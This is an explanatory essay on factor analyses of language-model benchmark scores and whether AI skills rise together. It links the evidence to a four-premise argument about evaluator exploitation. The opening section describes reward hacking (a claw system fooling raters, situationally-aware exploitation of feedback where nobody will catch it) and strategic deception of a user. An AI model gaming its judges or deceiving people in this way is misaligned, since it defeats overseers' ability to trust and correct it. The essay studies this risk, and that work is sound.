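# Do AI Skills Rise Together? Factor Studies of Language Models and the Premises of Evaluator Exploitation

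## The premises of the risk argument and how factor studies work

A factor study of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measures how far different skills go together. Researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and calculate how well a model's score on one predicts its scores on the others. Psychologists have done this with people since 1904 and developed most of the statistical methods. In both people and models, scores mostly rise together, and a single statistical factor accounts for a large share of the difference between weak and strong performers.

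The finding matters to the debate about AI risk because some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on one system having several properties at once. A system with all of them is much rarer than a system with any one of them if the properties occur independently, but it may be hardly any rarer if the properties are skills and skills occur together.

### The argument in four premises

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train and test it by having a person, a program or another model judge what it does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. But a judge can approve work that doesn't do what the developers wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes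 a case from 2017 in which researchers used human ratings to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the raters rewarded it. It could have learned this without knowing there was a camera.

In evaluator exploitation, a system deliberately gets a good verdict from whatever judges it without doing what the judge wanted. Ngo and colleagues describe a form of this called "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which the system behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in the feedback only where it predicts that nobody will catch it. The worry has four premises, all of which must hold for the same system.

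1. It knows that something is judging it.
2. It models what the judge sees and believes.
3. It can plan a course of action that depends on this knowledge.
4. It is disposed to carry such a plan out.

Knowing about the judge and modelling the judge are both part of what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the skill of identifying which facts about the world concern the system itself and using them to decide what to do. One of their examples is knowing which behaviour the human supervisors are looking for. They treat situational awareness as a skill that varies in degree and that behavioural tests can measure, and they make no claim about consciousness.

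Planning and disposition are harder to identify from a model's behavior. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned in training that agreeing with people earns good ratings, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. The output is the same in all three cases. Shi and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for the third, and ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chooses the output for that reason. By that standard, a benchmark that only counts false statements cannot establish premise 4.

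Knowing, modelling and planning are capability premises, about what a system can do, while the fourth is a disposition premise, about what it tends to do. Psychological testing has long had a similar division. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply such tests to AI, separates cognitive tests, which score speed or accuracy and treat higher scores as better, from personality tests, which record typical behaviour. Most AI benchmarks resemble the cognitive tests. A factor drawn from them can therefore help show whether the three capabilities occur together, but it doesn't show that a model with all three would use them against its judge.

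The probability that all three capability premises hold depends partly on whether they tend to hold together. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If they always hold or fail together, it is 0.5, four times as high. A sceptic who gives each premise a moderate probability and multiplies has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing, while a pessimist who treats "capable" as a single property has assumed that the premises hold or fail together. The way skills correlate across actual models is some evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

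### A worked example

Take four invented models and three invented benchmarks, each scored out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 40 |

This is a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lays out the usual steps for a much larger matrix.

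The analyst first standardises the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and the same spread. Otherwise mathematics, where the scores cover 60 points, would outweigh coding, where they cover 30. Model D's 80 in mathematics and 60 in coding both become +1.16, while its 40 in negotiation, which is exactly average, becomes 0.

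The next step is to calculate the correlations between columns. A correlation of 1 means that the models' scores on two benchmarks fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. Here mathematics and coding correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with negotiation at 0.55. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, a pattern called a positive manifold.

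The first principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The analyst chooses the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible between models. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise the analyst could always increase the variation by using bigger weights. For this table, the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.60 for coding and 0.52 for negotiation, which give models A, B, C and D scores of −1.30, −1.30, +1.20 and +1.40. Combining three scores into one inevitably loses information. A and B tie even though A is better at coding and B is better at mathematics, and D finishes ahead of C despite scoring 20 points less in negotiation.

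The weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance of the weighted sum is the first eigenvalue, here 2.27. Three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the first component explains 2.27 / 3, or 76%, of it. The second component, which contrasts negotiation with the other two benchmarks, has an eigenvalue of 0.53 and explains 18%. The third component, which contrasts mathematics with coding, explains the remaining 7%.

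A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the component. The loading is 0.91 for mathematics and coding and 0.78 for negotiation. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the component reproduces, which is 83% for mathematics and coding and 61% for negotiation. These shares average to the same 76% as before. Some authors, including Krakauer, report the weights as loadings. The weights are smaller and shrink as more benchmarks are added, so loadings from different papers may not be directly comparable.

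A dominant component or factor on which nearly all the benchmarks load positively is called a general capability factor. It describes differences between models, so the 76% figure does not describe any single model. If all four models had earned identical scores, there would be no correlations and no factor, however capable the models were.

### Components and factors

Principal component analysis summarises a table of scores, whereas factor analysis models how the scores arose. It assumes that each score is a loading times an unobserved factor, plus a part specific to that test, and that these specific parts are uncorrelated with each other. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests must then equal the product of their loadings.

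For the toy matrix, loadings of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.61 reproduce the correlations exactly, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.80 and 0.89 × 0.61 is about 0.55. The factor accounts for 66% of the variance, compared with 76% for the component. Most of the drop is in negotiation, where the factor accounts for only 38% of the variance, compared with 61% for the component. The component's figures are higher because they include some measurement noise and some variance specific to each test. The same twelve numbers therefore give rather different estimates of how far a general factor extends to social skill, depending on the method.

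The same gap affects the figure most often quoted for people. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical share of variance explained by the first principal component on a battery of cognitive tests, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, an article by psychologists who study how such tests correlate, gives the same range for the general factor. These cannot be quite the same quantity, because if four tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the first component explains 55% of the variance and a single factor explains 40%. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) fitted a general factor to four varied tests taken by British volunteers, and it accounted for a third of the variance. Researchers should check that both numbers came from the same method before concluding that models are more one-dimensional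 than people.

Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory factor analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the analyst looks at the pattern that results. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies the pattern beforehand (for example, that four tests depend on one factor, or six on two) and then measures how far the actual correlations depart from it. A confirmatory model is useful because it can fail, but it can fail only if there are more correlations than free quantities. The toy example fits three loadings to three correlations, so its perfect fit is not evidence for the model. With four benchmarks, there are six correlations and four loadings, so a single-factor model can fail to fit.

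Exploratory work needs a rule for how many factors to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, which means the component explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. The rule is easy to apply but lenient, because even random numbers produce a largest eigenvalue above 1. John Horn proposed a stricter method, parallel analysis, in Psychometrika in 1965. The researcher generates many random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. Krakauer makes the random tables by shuffling the actual scores.

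The toy matrix's first eigenvalue of 2.27 easily meets the Kaiser criterion, but random tables of four rows and three columns have a first eigenvalue averaging a little under 2, and many have one above 2.27. Four models are too few to establish a general factor, even when one seems to explain three quarters of the variance.

### One cause or many

The English psychologist Charles Spearman found the positive manifold in schoolchildren. The main table in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904) shows the correlations among preparatory school pupils' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every correlation is positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and tone discrimination. The key series had only 22 pupils. Spearman defended it by arguing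 that the correlation was more than twenty times its probable error, the margin of chance error then in use.

The order of the correlations impressed Spearman more than the fact that they were all positive. With the subjects arranged from classics to music, the correlations shrink steadily along each row and down each column, roughly as they should if each is a product of two loadings. The product rule also gives an exact check on any four tests. Under a single factor, if the tests are split into two pairs and the two correlations are multiplied, the result should be the same however the tests are paired. The classics–English and French–mathematics correlations multiply to 0.52, and the classics–mathematics and French–English correlations multiply to 0.47, so the products are nearly equal. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common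 fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that a group of functions could produce the same pattern with nothing common to all the tests. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) uses dice to represent the mental ingredients. Each imaginary boy gets a throw of 145 dice, and his mark on each of ten "tests" is the sum of a particular subset. Of these dice, 109 count toward one test each and the other 36 toward several, but none counts toward more than five. Two tests correlate to the extent that they share dice. For example, one pair of tests uses 20 and 21 dice with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

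Thomson and his students threw the dice for a class of 36 boys and treated the totals as exam marks. Spearman's criterion compares pairs of columns in the correlation table, and a value of 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor. Four pairs were strong enough to use, and their values averaged 1.04. Thomson also calculated how much the correlations from his arrangement would differ from those of one that did contain a general factor. The average difference was 0.016, too small to detect even with a thousand subjects. He concluded that the correlations could not settle whether general ability exists, and did not claim that it was a fiction.

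He later built this into a sampling theory of the mind, in which each test draws on some fraction of a great many elementary "bonds". If one test draws on a fraction p₁ and another on p₂, chance overlap gives an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂). Tests that draw on 64% and 36% of the bonds should correlate at 0.48, the same correlation Spearman's model gives for tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so the theory assumes what it was meant to replace. That seems right about the mature theory, but the objection has less force against Thomson's 1916 dice, where no ingredient could contribute to more than half the tests. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, fitted a modern version of the bonds model and found it statistically indistinguishable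 from Spearman's, though the two imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g* from psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is the statistical regularity, the first component of a battery of tests, and hardly anyone doubts that it exists in people. Psychological *g*, which is disputed, is a single capacity that causes the regularity. There is good evidence that the regularity does not depend on a particular choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of the biology of intelligence, reports that general factors from two different and diverse batteries correlate highly when the same people take both. But the bonds model would also predict this if both batteries sample widely, and according to the review, the cause of the correlations remains a mystery.

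For the capability premises, the two readings differ most over skills that nobody has yet tested. If one cause underlies all the skills, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at reading its judges. If the cause is overlap, it will improve at reading judges only as far as that skill uses the same ingredients, and a developer could strengthen the other skills with little effect on this one. Overlap can also arise from the tests themselves. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, which restates the sampling theory in modern terms, points out that on this view perfectly pure tests would not correlate at all, and that pure tests appear impossible to build. A negotiation benchmark for language models is impure because a model must also read the instructions and keep track of the offers, and a model that fails at either will look like a poor negotiator.

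## Factor analyses of public leaderboards

Factor analysis needs scores from many models on the same tests, and until about 2023 there were too few capable language models. Public leaderboards have since added many more. A leaderboard's operator runs every model on the same benchmarks and publishes the results, so anyone can download a score matrix without testing any models.

### Three factors from 29 models

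Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) believed that *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* was the first study of this kind. They took their scores from HELM, a Stanford University benchmark suite. They kept 27 of its 34 tasks and dropped the others because of missing scores, near-duplication or the lack of a clear cognitive basis. The 29 models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

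The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and found three factors. They named each factor after the tasks that loaded most highly on it. Summarising BBC articles and answering questions about film scripts loaded on "comprehension". Predicting the next piece of text in various collections of English loaded on "language modelling", and mathematical word problems and abstract pattern matching loaded on "reasoning". The largest factor explained 33% of the variance, and the three together explained 82%.

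The factors correlate at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and only 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling, where the confidence interval includes zero. Larger models did better on all three. The logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). A developer may therefore be able to improve one broad skill while making another worse.

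Three correlated factors are compatible with a general factor above them. By the product rule, a general factor with loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling would reproduce all three correlations. Comprehension would then be nearly identical to general capability, while reasoning would share only a quarter of its variance with general capability. The correlations are too imprecise for these loadings to be reliable, but this general factor is much weaker than those found in later studies.

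Burnell and colleagues warned that the sample of 29 models was small and the fit somewhat poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation was 0.26, where they want at most 0.08. They also ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples, and got almost the same three factors. But this check used the same models, so it doesn't test whether other models would give the same result.

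There is some reason to think they wouldn't. Burnell and colleagues also published each model's score on each factor. Two versions of InstructGPT, the OpenAI series that preceded ChatGPT, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two models contribute 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and contributes 56% of the variance. Two of the three factors therefore depend heavily on three models from one company.

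### From 85% to 66%

Later in 2023, David Ilić, an independent researcher, analysed a much larger sample in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, covering all 1,232 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. He expected several factors with a general one above them, but a single factor explained 85.4% of the variance. The average correlation between tests was 0.84.

He also tested whether the factor depended on the choice of tests. He randomly drew two separate sets of ten tests, extracted a factor from each, and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99. This is limited evidence because the procedure mostly compared MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with itself. Of the leaderboard's 60 tests, 57 were MMLU subjects. His replication on GLUE, an older leaderboard with ten tests of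 language understanding, is better evidence. It also found one factor, which explained 85% of the variance across 88 models.

TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fitted poorly. Its loading was 0.57, so the factor explained only 32% of its variance, while most of the other loadings were above 0.9. Parallel analysis gave two factors, and TruthfulQA was the only test that depended mainly on the second. Ilić dropped the second factor because it correlated at 0.80 with the first and raised the variance explained only to 87%. This is sensible for summarising the leaderboard, but the decision matters more to someone who wants to know whether truthfulness rises with the other scores.

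Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published the revised study in the journal *Intelligence* as *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many were slight variations on one another, and counting copies as separate models can make a correlation look more certain than it is. They removed models with nearly identical scores, models that had disappeared from the site, and models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. Two larger samples, with looser rules, gave much the same results.

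They built twelve tests from the available questions, three for each of four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All the correlations were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. But their planned model, with four abilities under one general factor, failed because it gave negative variances, which are impossible. Models with only one or two factors fitted poorly.

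A bifactor model did fit. In this model, every test depends on the general factor, and some tests also depend on a narrower "group" factor that is independent of it. The group factor covered knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and its highest loading, 0.96, was for a composite of mathematics and statistics questions. Ilić and Gignac chose this model after seeing the others fail, and they let three pairs of tests share extra variance to improve the fit. So the model describes these scores well, but it has not passed a proper confirmatory test.

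The fall from 85% to 66% has two likely causes. The first battery consisted mostly of knowledge questions, while half the tests in the second covered reasoning and mathematics. The bifactor model also assigns some of the variance shared by the knowledge and reading tests to the group factor, whereas a one-factor model can assign it only to the general factor.

Even 66% is more than the 40–50% that Ilić and Gignac cite for people. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions, which leaves very little measurement error to lower the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63, down from 0.73 for the full set. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests, for example, but verbal tests for people are similarly narrow and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

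They declined to call the factor intelligence because they define intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and a model that does well on material resembling its training may instead be showing achievement, as a well-prepared student does in an exam. They used the neutral term "artificial general ability" and left the question open, though they noted an argument by Gignac and a colleague that the evidence favours achievement. If the factor is achievement, it partly reflects how broadly each developer trained its model, and it is weak evidence about a skill that developers don't train for.

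In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and also settled on a bifactor model, with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, which predicted held-out answers better than a single factor did. Yet some questions still correlated after the bifactor model had accounted for all these factors. This violates local independence, the assumption that only the factors connect the answers. Hardy and colleagues also point out that many entries descend from a small number of base models. Even the 591 models therefore probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

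### Predicting one skill from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to know whether inexpensive, standard benchmarks could predict how models would do on harder tasks. They scored 77 base models (those without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

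The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The score matrix is thus close to low-rank, meaning that three numbers per model, instead of eight, are nearly enough to reconstruct the table. The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

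Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict performance on other tasks. They modelled the error rate on a task as σ(β·S + α), where S is a model's three component scores, β and α are constants fitted for that task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. They fitted the constants on 47 models trained with relatively little computing power and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both of which earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models score near chance and large ones suddenly succeed. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those based on computing power alone. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, where they again predicted well.

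They had similar success predicting scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. This is the closest any of these early studies came to the planning premise. Using weaker models, they predicted the scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on both collections and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one. These are only three predictions, but both models were well ahead of the ones used to fit the formula. The formula gave a lot of weight to programming, the skill that the third component mainly reflects. A component can therefore account for little of the variance on standard benchmarks and still matter a lot for a particular skill.

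### The same pattern in 2026

The models in these studies are now very old, but newer leaderboards with harder tests and much stronger models still give one dominant factor. In March 2026, a team that had adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models also ran a factor analysis on 156 models, using scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The ten benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents, instruction following and agent tasks. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which has science questions. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83.

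The team suspected that these benchmarks all measure similar things, so it built its own battery from tests of more basic abilities and gave it to ten models. In Raven's matrices, the model works out which item completes a pattern. In the spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the ones it has ruled out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it uses feedback to discover a sorting rule that changes from time to time.

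The ten models' overall scores on the battery correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, so the battery as a whole follows general capability closely. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with those averages at just 0.09. Among the six models that also had scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, the two tests correlated at 0.87. These results seem to reflect a visual reasoning skill that varies separately from the others. With only ten models, though, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

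A much larger collection of scores gives a similar result to the factor analysis. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, since developers choose which benchmarks to report. When they hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them, two factors worked best, and half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores. In the parts of the data with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance.

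### Why the studies disagree on the number of factors

In a 2026 critique, the ADeLe Team, which developed scales for rating the abilities a question demands, cites conflicting results like these as a reason to give up on factor analysis for AI. The team argues that the method needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI has neither. If nearly every model has a skill, or nearly every model lacks it, the skill can't explain differences between models and won't appear as a factor. A skill that no test measures won't appear either. On this view, Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić found one because they used different models and different tests.

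The studies support much of this. TruthfulQA had the weakest loading in Ilić's analysis, but for Burnell and colleagues it was one of the best measures of reasoning and correlated at 0.92 with mathematical word problems. Differences in scoring may have contributed, but the two studies also tested very different models. Ilić's choice of tests illustrates the point about missing skills. He discarded 38 of the 60 subtests because too many models scored no better than chance. The 2026 battery had the opposite problem. Nine of the ten models got a perfect score on the easy text version of the spatial memory test and the tenth got 0.95 out of 1, so the test barely separates them.

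Any set of sufficiently similar tests will produce a strong factor, whatever the tests measure, so a high share of variance doesn't show that a battery is broad, either. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on six kinds of creative task and found a single factor that explained 81.5% of the variance, more than the factor for the ten general benchmarks did. Dropping the story-writing tasks barely changed the figure.

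But the number of factors exaggerates the disagreement, because the studies used different rules for counting them. The size of the first component allows a more even comparison. If there are *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, the first component's eigenvalue must be at least 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, because a plain sum of the standardised scores already reaches that figure and the first component, by definition, does at least as well. For Burnell and colleagues, this gives at least 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6 out of a total of 27, or 58%. The 33% they report for their largest factor is lower because they rotated the factors, which makes them easier to interpret but spreads the variance among them.

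| Study | Models | Tests | First component explains | Factors or components kept | Grounds for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | at least 58% | 3 | Hull method |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | at least 85% | 1 | Several rules, overruling parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | at least 75% | 2 | Fit of the bifactor model |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | 3 | Variance explained and accuracy of predictions |
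| Analysis of March 2026 | 156 | 10 | at least 75% | 1 | Parallel analysis |

On this measure, every study has a dominant first component, but they disagree about whether to count the small ones. The number of components can vary even within a single dataset. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one component that explains almost 70% of the variance, which looks like a general factor, but parallel analysis of the same scores allows up to three components.

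The ADeLe Team is probably right that the range from 58% to 85% comes from the choice of tests and models. HELM's next-word prediction tasks are unlike anything in the other batteries, and instruction tuning had made some of the models worse at them. Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but some of the correlations in that dataset come from as few as five models. In the analysis of 156 models, the loadings for MMLU-Pro and a different programming benchmark imply a correlation of about 0.76.

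Two parts of the ADeLe Team's critique go too far. Models can have jagged abilities even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, though the team calls these claims inconsistent. If every model had the same jagged profile, excellent at law and terrible at counting, one factor could still account for the differences between them. The team also says that factor results have little power to predict performance on new benchmarks, but Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on tasks outside their original eight. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models with a median error of 4.83 points, using five of each model's scores and otherwise only data from before its release. However, all these predictions concern the kinds of task that people already put in benchmarks.

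### Strategic, social and self-knowledge tests

The gaps in the batteries matter more to the evaluator-exploitation argument than the number of factors does. None of the five batteries in the table included a test in which a model competes against an opponent, works out what someone else believes, or predicts its own behaviour. Ruan and colleagues did predict scores on two collections of agent tasks, one of which, AgentBench, includes a card game against an opponent. But they used only AgentBench's overall score, and they did not derive their components from it.

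A few tests come near the subject. HELM includes one that checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes and another that asks it to identify toxic comments, and both load on the reasoning factor. They test how a model interprets text about people, and nobody in the test reacts to the model. MMLU's questions on marketing and US foreign policy test knowledge. The closest test is τ²-Bench, one of the ten benchmarks in the March 2026 analysis. It has a model act as a customer service agent and work with a simulated customer. Its loading of 0.82 is some evidence that the ability to deal with another party correlates with general capability. But the customer wants help and the model's job is to give it, so the model gains nothing from working out how to mislead anyone. These studies provide no evidence on self-knowledge, and Ilić and Gignac state that they did not assess awareness.

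Adding one such test to a leaderboard wouldn't reveal a separate factor. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a standard result about random data: with *n* models and *k* unrelated benchmarks, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(*k*/*n*))². For 156 models and ten benchmarks, the limit is 1.57. A benchmark unrelated to all the others contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the analysis would treat it as noise. It would show up only as a test with a low loading, as TruthfulQA did. Researchers would need to give the same models several tests of social or strategic skill to find out whether it forms a separate factor.

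## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its second component

Older models score near zero on the newest benchmarks and newer models score near 100% on the oldest, so no small, fixed set of tests can separate them all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The current version combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its data cover some kinds of task that the earlier batteries lacked, such as operating a desktop computer and answering questions about videos.

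### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles chess ratings, which can place puzzles on the same scale as players. Each model has one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability. A model scores close to 0% if its ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and close to 100% if its ability is far above. The slope determines how fast the score climbs in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

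| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To get from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, because a model with scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one links the two. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power. The numbers are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude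 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

The curve can explain score differences that look like uneven skill. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems in mathematics and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. Because FrontierMath is further up the difficulty scale, the 59-point gap need not mean that the model has one mathematical skill and lacks another.

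Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = αC − αD, where p is the expected score. This is a single-factor model in which the slope, α, serves as the loading. The index therefore assumes a general capability factor and can't be evidence for one by itself. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. The evidence for a general factor comes from how well this simple model fits. Its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the same scores were used to estimate the abilities.

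"General" also means general across the benchmarks that Epoch collects, which Ho and colleagues think probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI, however good it is in its own field.

### Correlations within and between subjects

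Epoch has also published the correlations between benchmarks, which don't depend on the S-curve. It used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter if the best models' scores bunch up near 100%. The median correlation is 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones.

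Epoch AI contradicts itself on two of these details. The summary of the analysis gives 17 benchmarks, while the description of the method gives 15 and swaps the two category medians. The order in the summary must be right, because the same passage describes correlations between categories as "nearly as high" as those within them. An Epoch AI newsletter post also gives that order, with 15 benchmarks. 15 is probably the correct number, since the description of the filtering also ends with 15.

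"Nearly as high" is a bit generous for the correlation between categories. When the correlations are squared, one ranking accounts for 62% of the variation in another within categories and 46% between them. Still, a model's rank in coding is a good guide to its rank in mathematics. Correlations for individual pairs of benchmarks are less reliable, because Epoch required only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch also cautions that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

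### The second component

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index to look for what a single number leaves out.

He kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several results on a benchmark at different reasoning settings, he took the highest. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so he filled each remaining gap with an average of the scores of the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight. He did this on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)) as above, where going from 98% to 99% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%.

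The first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive, the largest being 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. Twelve benchmarks with weights between 0.19 and 0.30 made up 80% of the total. They range from programming to computer-aided design to video games, so no one subject dominates. In a parallel analysis, Burnham found that the first component was far larger than any in random data, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

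These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
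| VPCT | Predicts how a ball will fall from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at carrying out tasks on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its overall strength would suggest. Burnham couldn't see what these traits had in common until he showed the component's weights to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini both scored near the bottom, as one would expect if the component has little to do with overall strength.

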